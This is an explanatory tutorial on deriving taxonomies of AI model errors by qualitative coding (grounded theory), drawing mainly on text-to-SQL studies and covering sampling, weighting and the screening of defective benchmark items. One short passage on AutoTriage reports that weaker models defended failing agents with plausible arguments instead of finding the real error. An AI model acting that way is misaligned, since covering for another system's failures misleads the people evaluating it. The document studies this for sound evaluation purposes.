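# Building a taxonomy of AI model errors by qualitative coding, and what it adds to benchmark scores

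## What an accuracy score leaves out, and where qualitative coding comes from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for grading the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Its usual headline number is accuracy, the percentage of tasks on which a model's output passes the grading. If a model passes 80 tasks out of 100, its accuracy is 80%, and the 20 failures lower the score equally, whether the model misread the question, made a calculation error or gave the right answer in the wrong format.

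In qualitative error analysis, researchers read a model's failed outputs, note briefly what went wrong in each, group the notes into a taxonomy and count how often each kind of mistake occurs. Social scientists call this procedure coding, in a sense unrelated to programming.

Counting each type of error matters because models with the same accuracy can need different repairs. Suppose two systems translate plain-language questions into database queries, and each gets 80 of 100 right. In 15 of the first system's 20 failures, the query searches for customers in "Germany" or "France" while the database stores "DE" and "FR", so it finds nobody. In 15 of the second system's failures, the query leaves out a table it needs. For example, a query meant to find customers who ordered in May never uses the orders table. The first system needs a way to look up stored values before it writes a query, while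 the second needs a better description of how the tables connect. Fully repairing its main fault would raise either system's accuracy to 95%, but the other system's repair would add at most five points.

Such near-ties occur among recent models. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) tests whether language models revise a treatment recommendation correctly when one fact about the patient changes. GPT-5 earned full marks on 36.0% of cases and Grok 4.20 on 35.4%. Of the six models compared, GPT-5 did best when the changed case lacked a biomarker result, and Grok did best when an earlier treatment had failed or the patient's surgery status was different. Grok also gave fewer wholly wrong answers than GPT-5 (40.8% against 50.6%) because more of its answers earned half marks.

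Those results sort failures by the kind of question, which is an easy way to learn more than the overall score shows, but it doesn't identify the cause. Grok's leading score on changes of surgery status was only 17.2%, and a model might do badly there because it overlooked the change, or because it noticed the change but did not know what surgery implies for treatment. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on a hard question proves competence, whereas failure can have many causes, so an analyst has to examine the answer as well as the question. The paper is right about failure, but its claim about success is too strong, since a model can guess or remember an answer.

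Comparing which cases different methods miss does not show why they miss them either. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting real users' decisions, compares three ways of giving GPT-5.4 a user's history: raw recent records, a summary profile, and retrieved evidence. Many errors recurred under all three, which suggests that some cases are hard whichever of the three is used, and each method also had errors of its own. But two methods can miss the same case for different reasons, and finding out whether they did requires reading the outputs.

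### Grounded theory

The procedure for sorting out those reasons is much older than AI models. In 1967, the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss argued in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* that discovering theory from data was as important as testing it, and offered a systematic way to do so. The concepts in a "grounded" theory come from the observations, whereas a conventional study starts with a hypothesis and looks for evidence.

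In *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis*, Glaser (1965) had already described the central routine, constant comparison. Whenever analysts assign an incident to a category, they compare it with the incidents already there. Glaser studied nurses' reactions to dying patients. Remarks such as "He was so young" suggested a category he named "social loss", the nurse's estimate of how much the patient's family, occupation or society would lose by the death. Comparing incidents soon showed that nurses saw some patients as a greater loss than others, and that care tended to vary accordingly. Error analysts use the same routine when they check each new failure against their existing labels and revise the labels that do not fit.

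Glaser's stopping rule is also still in use. Once further incidents show nothing new about a category, the category is saturated, and the analyst codes only incidents that depart from the pattern. Glaser found that nurses' estimates of social loss started from the patient's age, and he stopped coding incidents that confirmed this. He still coded the later case of an 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality".

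Strauss later worked with Juliet Corbin, a nursing researcher, and their version is the one that most often appears in studies of model errors. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, distinguish three kinds of coding:

- **Open coding** breaks the data into incidents, compares them and gives similar ones the same label. Several things that nurses do to soothe a patient might become "comfort work".
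- **Axial coding** relates categories to their subcategories and checks the proposed relations against the data. For comfort work, the analyst would look for the conditions that prompt it, the forms it takes and its consequences.
- **Selective coding** ties all the categories to one core category, the central phenomenon of the study.

These are ways of working more than stages. *An Introduction to Grounded Theory with a Special Focus on Axial Coding* (Vollstedt and Rezat, 2019) stresses that researchers move back and forth between them.

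In an error analysis, an incident is something a reader notices in a failed output or in a trace, the full record of a model's steps on one task. The reader, who may be a person or a language model, is called a coder, and the short label they attach to an incident is a code. The codebook is the current list of codes, with definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. Error types are the categories of the finished taxonomy, each with a definition and a rule for applying it. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) uses this method to study models that must read text from an image. Its benchmark scores showed that accuracy fell when text was shown as an image, "but not why", so the paper analyzed a sample of 1,000 errors using open coding, constant comparison and axial coding. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) adds selective coding to these steps in its taxonomy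 of failures by agents that carry out research tasks.

The method changed when it moved from studies of hospital wards to benchmarks. Glaser meant constant comparison to suggest theories, not to test them, and he said it would not guarantee that two analysts working separately would reach the same result. Corbin and Strauss observed that grounded theorists do not normally count incidents and that a researcher who is busy counting may miss something new, though they allowed counting afterwards. An error study needs counts, and counts mean little if they depend on who did the labelling. Analysts therefore build the categories through open exploration, as in grounded theory, then stop changing them and use them to count errors.

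Corbin and Strauss also complained about researchers who say they are doing grounded theory but use only some of its procedures. That complaint could apply to a study that stops at axial coding. Stopping there does little harm as long as readers treat the taxonomy as an organized description of failures and not as a theory of what causes them. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) similarly distinguishes the failures that researchers observe, the categories they choose for grouping them, and the underlying failure modes, which nobody observes directly. The categories depend on how finely the researcher divides the failures, and they are at best a noisy proxy for the underlying modes. Interventions form a further level, since one fix may act on several categories at once.

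### Derived and fixed taxonomies

Glaser and Strauss came to disagree about how much a researcher should know beforehand. As Vollstedt and Rezat recount, Glaser wanted the analyst to enter the field with as few fixed ideas as possible, while Strauss and Corbin accepted the literature and professional experience as sources of insight. Error analysts face a similar choice in practice between deriving a taxonomy from the outputs in front of them and assigning each failure to an entry in a list fixed in advance. They can also combine the two. *Applying qualitative methods to experimental designs*, a tutorial for behavioural scientists, describes taking some codes from theory, called a priori codes, while staying open to unexpected themes.

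A fixed list of errors saves labour and makes results comparable across models and over time, but coders tend to find only what is on the list. The analysis of deep research agents instead derived its taxonomy from its data, to avoid the omissions that come from relying only on researchers' intuition or earlier publications. However, a derived taxonomy may fit only the data it came from. *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (2024) reports that error taxonomies in that field are often specific to particular datasets, and proposes a more general one that others can extend as new errors appear.

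Ashury-Tahan and colleagues meet both needs. Their procedure, ErrorMap, uses a language model to derive a new taxonomy for any models and tasks an analyst chooses. They also ran it once on a broad sample, about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, and published the resulting 17 categories as a fixed list, ErrorAtlas, for others to apply. The second most common category was omitting something the task required, which they found was hardly discussed in earlier taxonomies. A coder using one of those taxonomies might well have put such failures in another category. "Derived" and "fixed" describe how an analyst uses a taxonomy more than the taxonomy itself, since a fixed list, like ErrorAtlas, was often derived from failures that someone else studied.

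### The text-to-SQL study

*An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery and Repair* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the whole process on a manageable scale. It derives a taxonomy from the failures of three text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions in ordinary language into queries in the database language SQL. The extended version, *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023), adds a fourth system built on GPT-4. The stated aim of both versions is to "complement the quantitative benchmark with the qualitative analysis" of the models.

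Following the examples takes only a little SQL. A database keeps its data in tables, with a row for each entry and a column for each kind of fact. `SELECT` names the columns to return, `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` sets a condition that rows must meet. To find an airline's abbreviation, one writes:

`SELECT Abbreviation FROM AIRLINES WHERE Airline = "JetBlue Airways"`

`JOIN` connects tables. If one table holds students' names and another holds addresses, a query for the students who live in Haiti has to join the two by matching each student's address number. `UNION` merges the results of two queries into one list, such as everyone who appears in a table of students or a table of teachers.

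The questions came from Spider, a benchmark of around 10,000 questions about databases on many subjects. Spider's official test set was not public, so Ning and colleagues split the public questions into 5,483 for training and 2,288 for testing (627 easy, 1,082 medium and 579 hard), with no database in both sets. They left out the questions that Spider rates "extra hard", on which even the best system scored below 50%. They retrained three of the systems on the new training set. The fourth, DIN-SQL with GPT-4, needed no retraining because it works from a few examples in its prompt.

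| System | Distinctive approach | Accuracy on the 2,288 questions | Failures | Accuracy originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmBop | Combines small pieces of a query into larger ones | 81.2% | 431 | 71.1% |
| BRIDGE | Encodes the question together with the database's structure, then writes the query in sequence | 62.7% | 853 | 68.3% |
| GAZP | Generates practice data for each new database and adapts to it | 53.6% | 1,062 | 53.5% |
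| DIN-SQL with GPT-4 | Splits the task into steps for a language model, which also corrects its own draft | 86.7% | 304 | 85.3% |

Ning and colleagues describe the new accuracies as close to the original ones, which is true for GAZP and DIN-SQL, but SmBop gained ten points and BRIDGE lost almost six. Dropping the hardest questions should have helped every system, so the retraining or the new division of the data must also have affected the results. The error counts therefore describe these systems on these questions, and another selection could have produced a different mix of errors.

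A failure in this study is a query that returns a different result from the reference query when both run on the database. Differently worded queries that return the same result pass. One question that all four systems missed was "How many games are played for all students?" The reference query adds up a column of games played:

`SELECT sum(gamesplayed) FROM Sportsinfo`

DIN-SQL with GPT-4 instead counted entries in another table:

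`SELECT COUNT(GameID) FROM Plays_Games`

For accuracy this is one failure. The coders found three error types in it: the wrong table, the wrong column and the wrong function.

All four systems are now outdated. GPT-4, the most capable component among them, is generations behind the models in the 2026 studies, and the accuracies in the table don't show what text-to-SQL systems can do today. The study is still useful for its method, which Ning and colleagues document from the first sample of 40 failed queries to the final counts.

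To do the same for a current model, an analyst first chooses which failures to read, setting aside sound outputs that were marked as failures because the benchmark had a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a faulty grader. The analyst then open-codes a first sample to produce a codebook, and uses axial coding to group the codes into error types. Several coders independently label the same cases to measure their agreement before people or language models code the rest. The analyst counts the errors of each type, considers these counts alongside the accuracy score, chooses a repair, and runs the repaired system to see whether the targeted error type has become rarer.

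## Choosing which outputs to code, and setting aside the benchmark's own mistakes

A taxonomy can include only the mistakes that appear in the outputs its coders read, so the choice of outputs shapes the findings.

### Models and runs

Ning and colleagues picked four text-to-SQL systems that work in different ways, which helps show whether an error type is specific to one design or common to all of them. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) had less choice. In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, they studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions about measurements taken over time, such as which of two series has the wider swings. They wanted to read the models' reasoning as well as the answers, so they needed capable models that reveal their reasoning, can call tools and would run on their own computers. They chose gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b, noting that commercial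 models are generally more capable but hide or restrict their reasoning. Choosing models that reveal their reasoning gives coders more to read, but the share of each error type may not carry over to stronger systems.

Language models can also give different outputs on the same task, so the analyst has to decide which runs to code. If some tasks have ten runs and others have one, a random sample of all the runs will overrepresent the tasks with ten. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, avoided this by randomly choosing one run per task when it assessed whether agents' code was good enough to merge into a real software project. Its staff checked each submission for five failure modes, including missing core functionality and inadequate tests, and compared their judgments with automatic test results. Sampling one run per task gives every task equal weight, but it can't show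 whether the model would repeat a mistake if it tried the same task again.

Analysts should exclude runs that never tested the model, such as those where someone misconfigured the agent's software environment. They should be more careful with runs that hit a time or length limit. On one of Rechtorík and colleagues' benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b hit its reasoning limit before finishing in 26.8% of answers when it had to work from the raw numbers without writing code, and in 4.2% when it had code and no raw numbers. Discarding the unfinished answers as technical faults would have hidden one of the clearest differences between the two setups.

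Leaving out hard tasks changes the mix of errors too. One of the "extra hard" Spider questions that Ning and colleagues excluded asks which TV channels show cartoons by both of two named directors. Its reference query finds the channels for each director and uses the SQL keyword `INTERSECT` to keep those on both lists. Mistakes with `INTERSECT` would probably have made up a larger share of the errors if such questions had stayed in.

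### Why successes matter too

Many error studies code only failures. That is enough to describe the failures, but not to show that a behaviour causes them, because the behaviour may be just as common when the model succeeds. For example, if an agent skips testing its finished code in 60% of its failed runs and 60% of its successful runs, skipping the test does not help predict which runs will fail.

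Rechtorík and colleagues designed their taxonomy to apply to both correct and incorrect answers. It is a questionnaire that a language model filled in for every output. One item records whether the answer's basic strategy was unsuitable for the question. Among answers given without code, 1,147 had an unsuitable strategy, and 88% of those were incorrect. The study's other figures imply that only about 18% of the rest were incorrect, so unsuitable strategies are clearly associated with failure. Coding the correct answers also identified roughly 140 that used an unsuitable strategy, which count as full successes in an accuracy score.

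Those percentages probably overstate the link. The language model that filled in the questionnaire had access to the correct answer, which may have made it more likely to label a failed strategy unsuitable. Some questions are also hard to approach sensibly without code. On questions about volatility, for example, gpt-oss-120b scored only 15.0% from the raw numbers. A hard question can lead to both a poor strategy and a wrong answer, even if the strategy has little effect on the answer.

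Ning and colleagues also needed correct queries when they moved from describing errors to explaining them. They suspected that text-to-SQL systems make errors when they give weight to different words in the question than a person would. Two SQL experts marked the words they considered important, and the researchers measured how much these overlapped with the words that most influenced a model's output. They did this for correct queries as well as failed ones, because failures alone could not have tested the idea, and found a significant difference between the two.

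Even comparing failures with successes can mislead if the tasks differ in difficulty. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) examined three coding agents and found that their failed runs were consistently longer than their successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average, by between 14% and 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Hard tasks take more steps and also produce more failures, which is why long runs had seemed to cause failure.

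Runs on the same task come from different agents, and the better agents may simply take more steps. Running one agent many times on each task would hold both constant, but the data contain only one run of each agent on each task. Even then, if the successful runs differed in some behaviour, an analyst would have to change that behaviour and rerun the agent to find out whether it caused the success.

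### Drawing the sample

Ning and colleagues coded all 2,650 failures of their four systems, so they had no sampling error. Few studies can do this. The simplest alternative is to code a random sample of all the failures, whose mix of errors differs from that of the full set only by chance. However, most of the sample comes from the worst models and the largest datasets, and a good model may contribute only a few cases.

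A stratified sample fixes that by dividing the outputs into groups and drawing from each one. Rechtorík and colleagues tested possible automatic coders on three outputs from each of the 12 combinations of dataset, model and setup, chosen so that each set of three included at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The 36 outputs cover every combination, but three are too few to estimate how common an error is within a combination.

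A capped sample sets a maximum number of errors for each group. *Reading, Not Thinking*, the study of models that read text from images, developed its codes on a first sample of 1,000 errors, spread uniformly across models, datasets and input modes. To count how often each finished category occurred, it then took up to 150 errors from each of 33 pairings of a model with a dataset. This yielded 4,195 errors rather than the maximum of 4,950, because some pairings had fewer than 150 errors.

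Capping the number of failures coded per model saves a lot of work, but it makes the coded errors unrepresentative of the total unless the analyst corrects for it. If model A has 1,000 failures and model B has 150, and the coders read 150 from each, model A accounts for about 87% of all failures but only half of the coded ones.

| | Model A | Model B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 1,000 | 150 | 1,150 |
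| Failures coded | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Calculation errors among those coded | 60 (40%) | 15 (10%) | 75 (25%) |
| Estimated calculation errors among all failures | 400 | 15 | 415 (36%) |

Simply pooling the coded cases gives 75 out of 300, or 25%. But each coded failure from A stands for 6.7 failures, while each one from B stands only for itself. To estimate the share among all failures, the analyst multiplies each model's error share by its number of failures, adds the results and divides by the total:

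(0.40 × 1,000 + 0.10 × 150) ÷ 1,150 = 415 ÷ 1,150 ≈ 36%

The 25% is the average of the two models' error shares, and it is useful for describing a typical model. An analyst who wants to know what most often goes wrong across the benchmark should use the 36%. Neither figure shows the large difference between the models, so a study should also report the 40% and the 10%. A's 40% has a margin of error because it comes from a sample, whereas the coders read all of B's failures.

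The imbalance in a real study can be larger than in this example. The accuracies in *Reading, Not Thinking* imply that, over the three input modes in its error analysis, Pixtral-12B made about 3,700 errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-5.2 made about 300. A cap of 150 covers 4% of Pixtral's errors and half of GPT-5.2's. The paper recommends interpreting its results in aggregate because 150 cases are too few for detailed claims about a single pairing. Aggregating reduces chance variation, but the cap distorts aggregate percentages, and the paper's breakdowns by input mode and dataset give percentages of the coded errors rather than of all errors.

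Samples that include successes need weights for the same reason. Suppose a model succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs. The coders read 100 successes and all 100 failures, and find some behaviour in 20 of the successes and 40 of the failures. In the sample, two-thirds of the runs with that behaviour failed. Among all 1,000 runs, however, the behaviour would occur in about 180 successes and 40 failures, so only 18% of the runs with it fail. The behaviour is still a warning sign, since only 8% of the runs without it fail.

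### What the coder sees

Ning and colleagues built an interface that showed coders the question, the reference query, the system's query, the tables involved and the execution result. They asked coders what was wrong with the system's query "in comparison to the ground truth". A reference answer makes coding faster and more consistent, but it also encourages coders to treat every departure from it as an error, including those the question allows.

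A coder who sees only a short answer can't say much about why it is wrong. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, the coder saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 618 characters per response when it received a question as text and only 32 when it received the same question as an image. A response that short contains little beyond the answer, so a coder can hardly tell whether the model lacked a fact or reasoned badly from facts it had. The paper reports that the boundary between factual and reasoning errors was the most contested in its taxonomy. The paper's main conclusion, that image input leaves a model's knowledge and reasoning ability intact, depends on telling the two apart.

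Traces help with this problem, although they take much longer to read. The time-series coders could see the model's reasoning, its code and what the code returned. In one case the code never ran because of repeated syntax errors, and the model assumed that two series were positively correlated. A coder who saw only the final answer might have concluded that the model did not understand correlation.

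### When the benchmark is wrong

A coder who trusts a wrong reference answer will record the benchmark's mistake as the model's. One of the examples that Ning and colleagues print appears to be such a case. The question is "What are the different membership levels?", and DIN-SQL with GPT-4 wrote a query that lists them:

`SELECT DISTINCT Level FROM member`

The reference query counts them instead:

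`SELECT count(DISTINCT level) FROM member`

The question asks which levels there are, not how many, so the query that DIN-SQL and BRIDGE both wrote looks right. The coders nevertheless recorded an error in the use of functions such as `count` for all four systems. SmBop and GAZP had also left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that removes repeats, so their queries would list a level once for every member who holds it. The coders recorded this too, and it is a real mistake. Discarding a defective item like this one without reading the outputs would therefore miss real mistakes by the systems.

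Benchmark defects account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose that 30 items in a benchmark of 1,000 mark every correct answer wrong. Those items make up 10% of the failures of a model that fails 300 items, but half the failures of a model that fails 60. A taxonomy built from the better model's failures could therefore largely describe the benchmark's errors instead of the model's.

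In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how common defects are in two successors to the original Spider questions. One was BIRD Mini-Dev, which has 500 items (498 without duplicates) selected from the widely used BIRD benchmark. The other was Spider 2.0-Snow, where they could check only the 121 items with public reference queries.

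The audit had three stages. First, an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model tested each item against its database, running one query after another for up to 30 rounds, and reported whether the item was wrong or ambiguous. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every flagged item by running their own queries and looking up specialist definitions, and all four discussed any disagreement. Finally, the researchers searched the same databases for more cases of the mistakes they had found, and for BIRD they added defects from an earlier audit by a team at Arcwise.

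The agent flagged 274 BIRD items, and the researchers confirmed 228 of them. The last stage brought the total to 263 of 498, or 52.8%. In Spider 2.0-Snow they confirmed 70 of 79 flagged items and ended with 76 of 121, or 62.8%. They sorted the defects into four patterns, and one item could show several:

| Defect | Example from BIRD | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 defective items) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 defective items) |
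|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them | 77 (29%) | 37 (49%) |
| The query does not fit the database | An event has several budget entries, but the query fails to add them up | 152 (58%) | 44 (58%) |
| The item relies on wrong domain knowledge | The annotator treats "grades 1 through 12" as "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 (11%) | 9 (12%) |
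| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 (30%) | 18 (24%) |

These patterns also show that the errors a coder can find depend on the evidence the coder examines. Reading the question and query side by side is enough to find a mismatch between them, but finding the most common pattern, a query that does not fit the database, requires inspecting the database.

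The true number of defects may be higher still. The agent missed 23 of the 161 defects that Arcwise had found in BIRD, and people read an unflagged item only if it resembled a known case or appeared in Arcwise's list. But a defective item does not always cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. A wrong reference query can still return the right result, and a system may guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. The defect counts therefore do not show that over half of all recorded failures on these benchmarks are spurious.

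To see how the defects affect scores, Jin and colleagues drew 100 random items from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected the 48 that needed it. Most corrections changed the reference query, and many changed the question or its background information. In six cases they changed the database, because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result. They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions. On average, 16.4 items per system changed from failure to success and 8.0 changed from success to failure.

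CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%. For 12 of the items it gained, the researchers had corrected only the reference query, and in 11 of those, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one. At least 11 of its 38 original failures were therefore correct outputs that an error analyst would have coded as mistakes.

The defects had also hidden real failures. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%, and two of its queries had originally passed because they and the annotator's query left out the same `DISTINCT`. Coders who read only failures would have missed these two queries.

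After the 100 items were corrected, 12 of the 16 systems gained accuracy and four lost it. MAC-SQL rose from 14th place to 5th. GSR fell from 4th to 13th, although its accuracy rose slightly, because other systems gained much more. Systems moved five places on average. Each item is worth a percentage point, so some of the movement may be chance. But the ranking on the uncorrected 100 items was close to the ranking on the full development set (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order), while its correlation with the corrected ranking was only 0.32. The small sample therefore cannot account for most of the change.

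### Telling model errors from task defects

A task that every system fails is especially suspect. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, although each required changing at most ten lines in one file and human annotators had estimated that it would take under an hour. They compared the best agents' code changes with the reference solutions and attributed ten of the failures to poor judgment about the software's structure. Typically, the agent had fixed a symptom in one part of the program, while the reference solution fixed the cause in another.

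That explanation is convincing for some tasks. One bug doubled a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it. The best agent edited four files that control the display, whereas the reference solution changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. But the comparison assumes the reference solution and its tests are right. For another task, the paper summarizes the gap between agent and reference as "Issue's fix → Redesign", which suggests the agent made the change proposed in the bug report while the reference solution redesigned the code. If so, the fault may lie with the task, because the report gave the agent no reason to attempt a redesign.

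In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang present a taxonomy that separates a coding agent's failures from task defects such as ambiguous specifications, unreliable tests and broken environments. The distinction matters for training as well as evaluation, because a model that loses reward for a sound answer learns to avoid giving it. Their system, AutoTriage, uses a language model to investigate each failure. They tried three models, each with three levels of access: reading the text of the case, inspecting the files, or running code in an isolated copy of the environment.

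*Verifying the Verifiers* appeared in several versions at workshops of the 2026 ICLR conference, and their figures differ. The version by Hu and colleagues covers one software-engineering benchmark. Its human coders agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.929. The best configuration of AutoTriage, GPT-5.2 Codex with permission to run code, reached 0.833. Another version uses a sample of 158 from two benchmarks and reports a human kappa above 0.84. It finds that the rate of task defects varies significantly between benchmarks, so an analyst can't use one benchmark's defect rate to correct another's results.

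Being able to run code helped some models more than others. Hu and colleagues also found that weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and defended the agent with plausible arguments instead of finding what had gone wrong. A weak automatic screener could therefore remove real errors from the sample, while a coder who trusts the reference answer too much would count the benchmark's mistakes as model errors.

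### A screening procedure

The following steps combine the safeguards in these studies with some precautions that follow from their weaknesses.

1. Run the reference answer through the grader. If it fails, the grader or the environment is broken. Then rerun some of the failed outputs in a fresh environment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a general form of this check, differential testing, in which the analyst changes the agent, the test software or the environment and sees whether the failure persists. It warns that measurement errors can otherwise pass for model failures.

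2. Look closely at items that every system fails, items on which several systems give the same "wrong" answer, and items that share a database or test suite with a known defect. Check a random selection of the other items too, including some that the systems passed. A search limited to suspicious failures cannot estimate how common defects are, and it misses wrong outputs that the grader accepted.

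3. Ask someone who knows the subject to answer the question before they see either the reference answer or the model's. They should have the same materials as the model, and be able to run queries or code. An AI agent can gather evidence cheaply: the one that Jin and colleagues used cost an average of $0.44 per BIRD item. A person should still make the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* keeps the automated proposal separate from the attribution that a person signs, and cautions that combining several automated readers does not by itself make the result reliable.

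4. Record whether the cause is a model error, a benchmark defect, both or undecided. SmBop's answer to the membership question belongs under "both". Report how many cases remain undecided, because forcing them into one of the other groups would make the taxonomy look more certain than it is.

5. Correct each defective item or drop it for every system. Removing only the failures would leave other systems with credit for passing a faulty item. After correcting a reference answer, regrade all the outputs, including those that passed. After rewording a question, run the systems again, since their old outputs answered a different question.

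6. Recalculate the number of failures before weighting the sample. In the earlier example, suppose that 9 of A's 150 coded failures and 60 of B's turn out to be sound, and that the coders had labelled none of these as calculation errors. A then has about 940 real failures and B has 90. The share of calculation errors rises from 40% to 43% for A, from 10% to 17% for B, and from 36% to 40% for the two together.

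## Reading failures and writing the first codebook

After removing the benchmark's own mistakes from the sample, the coders read the remaining failed outputs and label each one without a fixed list of categories, a method called open coding. They revise the labels as they read more cases, until they have a codebook that other people can apply.

Ning and colleagues started with a random 40 of their 2,650 failed queries. Four of the researchers, who all knew SQL well, open-coded these with three questions in mind:

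1. What are the errors in the system's query, compared with the reference query?
2. Which part of the query does each error occur in?
3. Do the codes cover all the errors in the query?

Asking coders where a mistake occurs makes the code easy for someone else to check. Asking whether their codes cover everything discourages them from stopping at the first mistake they see.

### Open-coding one question

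Take again the question "How many games are played for all students?", whose reference query adds up the `gamesplayed` column of the table `Sportsinfo`. The four systems wrote:

| System | Query |
|---|---|
| DIN-SQL with GPT-4 | `SELECT COUNT(GameID) FROM Plays_Games` |
| SmBop | `SELECT COUNT(*), stuid FROM plays_games` |
| BRIDGE | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Plays_Games` |
| GAZP | `SELECT count(*) FROM Plays_Games` |

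`COUNT(*)` counts the rows of a table. An aggregation function, such as `COUNT` or `SUM`, computes a single value from many rows. Capital letters make no difference here, so BRIDGE and GAZP wrote the same query. A coder first makes plain notes on how each query differs from the reference, then shortens each note to a code. Ning and colleagues' coders assigned the codes in the next table, and the notes show what a coder might have written first.

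| Note | Systems | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reads `Plays_Games`, but the reference reads `Sportsinfo` | All four | Wrong table in `SELECT` |
| Never uses the column `gamesplayed` | All four | Wrong column in `SELECT` |
| Counts entries, but the reference adds up numbers | All four | Wrong aggregation function |
| Also returns a student's ID, which nobody asked for | SmBop | Redundant column in `SELECT` |

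The notes preserve details that the codes lose. For instance, the coders recorded a wrong column for the three systems that used `COUNT(*)`, which names no column. The code fits if it means "the query does not use the column it needs", but its name suggests that the system picked a different column. Coders who still have their notes can spot the mismatch and reword the code.

The three errors that all the systems share may also come from a single choice, that of the `Plays_Games` table. If the table has one row for each game a student plays, a system that chooses it has no `gamesplayed` column to add up, so it would naturally count rows. This is a guess about the cause, so it belongs in a separate comment and not in the codes. Another comment could flag the question as possibly ambiguous, since counting the entries in a table called `Plays_Games` is a reasonable reading.

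An agent's trace is much longer than a one-line query, so a code for it is hard to check unless the code points to a place in the trace. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a system of language models that applies grounded theory to traces. It stores each open code with the steps the code refers to and a short quotation from those steps. The codes are two to five words long and describe a pattern of behaviour, such as "persist through validation hurdles", rather than the individual commands the agent ran.

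### From notes to a codebook

Ning and colleagues' four coders put their codes in a shared spreadsheet, with each failed query beside its reference, and discussed them until they agreed on a first codebook. They needed to talk because coders who work separately invent different names for the same thing and use the same name for different things. Mahmud, Faisal and colleagues (2021) had both problems in *Code to Comment Translation*, a study of models that describe computer code in plain language. They agreed on a first set of labels after reading the models' outputs for only 15 pieces of code. Pairs of coders then disagreed on about 82% of the next 148. After a long discussion, they disagreed on about 27% of a further 50.

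In such discussions, coders merge, split and remove codes. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models break working code when users ask for one change after another. Three coders independently open-coded 100 failures. They merged codes with the same meaning, split those that covered more than one mechanism, and dropped those that were too rare or too vague to apply consistently.

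Another question from the text-to-SQL study shows why splitting a code can be worthwhile. The task was to find TV channels that have high-definition TV, and the reference query checks for "yes" in the column `high_definition_TV`. DIN-SQL's query used "Yes", BRIDGE's used "t", SmBop's used `1` and GAZP's used "definition". One code, "wrong value", would cover all four, but the final list has separate codes for wrong capitals, wrong singular or plural, synonyms, and other wrong values. These mistakes need different fixes. For example, ignoring capitals would have corrected DIN-SQL's query but not GAZP's.

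The coders filed BRIDGE's "t" as a synonym and SmBop's `1` as another wrong value, although both are common ways of writing "yes". The names of the codes don't explain the difference. A good codebook entry would settle it by stating what the code means, which cases it includes, which it excludes and where those go instead. An entry for the synonym code could look like this:

| Part | Value synonym error in `WHERE` |
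|---|---|
| Definition | The condition tests the right column for the intended value, but expresses that value differently from the database. |
| Include | Abbreviations, words with the same meaning, and other symbols for "yes" and "no". |
| Exclude | Values that differ only in capitals (use "value case error") or only in number (use "value plurality error"). Values that mean something else (use "other wrong value"). |
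| Example | `high_definition_TV = "t"`, where the database stores "yes". |

Under this entry, SmBop's `1` becomes a synonym error. A team could instead decide that numbers never count as synonyms, and either rule would work if all the coders followed it.

Other studies use almost the same format. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), which covers codebooks written by language models, specifies a definition, inclusion and exclusion criteria, and an example for each code. It also treats a code broad enough to cover most of the cases as defective. Ma and colleagues kept a code only if the pattern recurred, coders could tell the code from neighbouring ones, and a concrete rule could support the decision.

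### Testing the codebook on new cases

A codebook built from 40 failures is bound to be incomplete. Ning and colleagues' final list has 40 error types, and their counts imply that 40 random failures would contain about 24 of them on average. They therefore tested and revised the codebook in three more rounds. In each round, the four coders applied the current version to 40 new failures and wrote a short description of any error it did not cover. They then measured their agreement and discussed which codes to add, merge, remove or reorganize.

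After the third round they judged the codebook stable and their agreement sufficient, and two coders then labeled the remaining 2,490 failures. In their software, they clicked the faulty part of the query and then ticked the error types. It also had a text box for errors not on the list.

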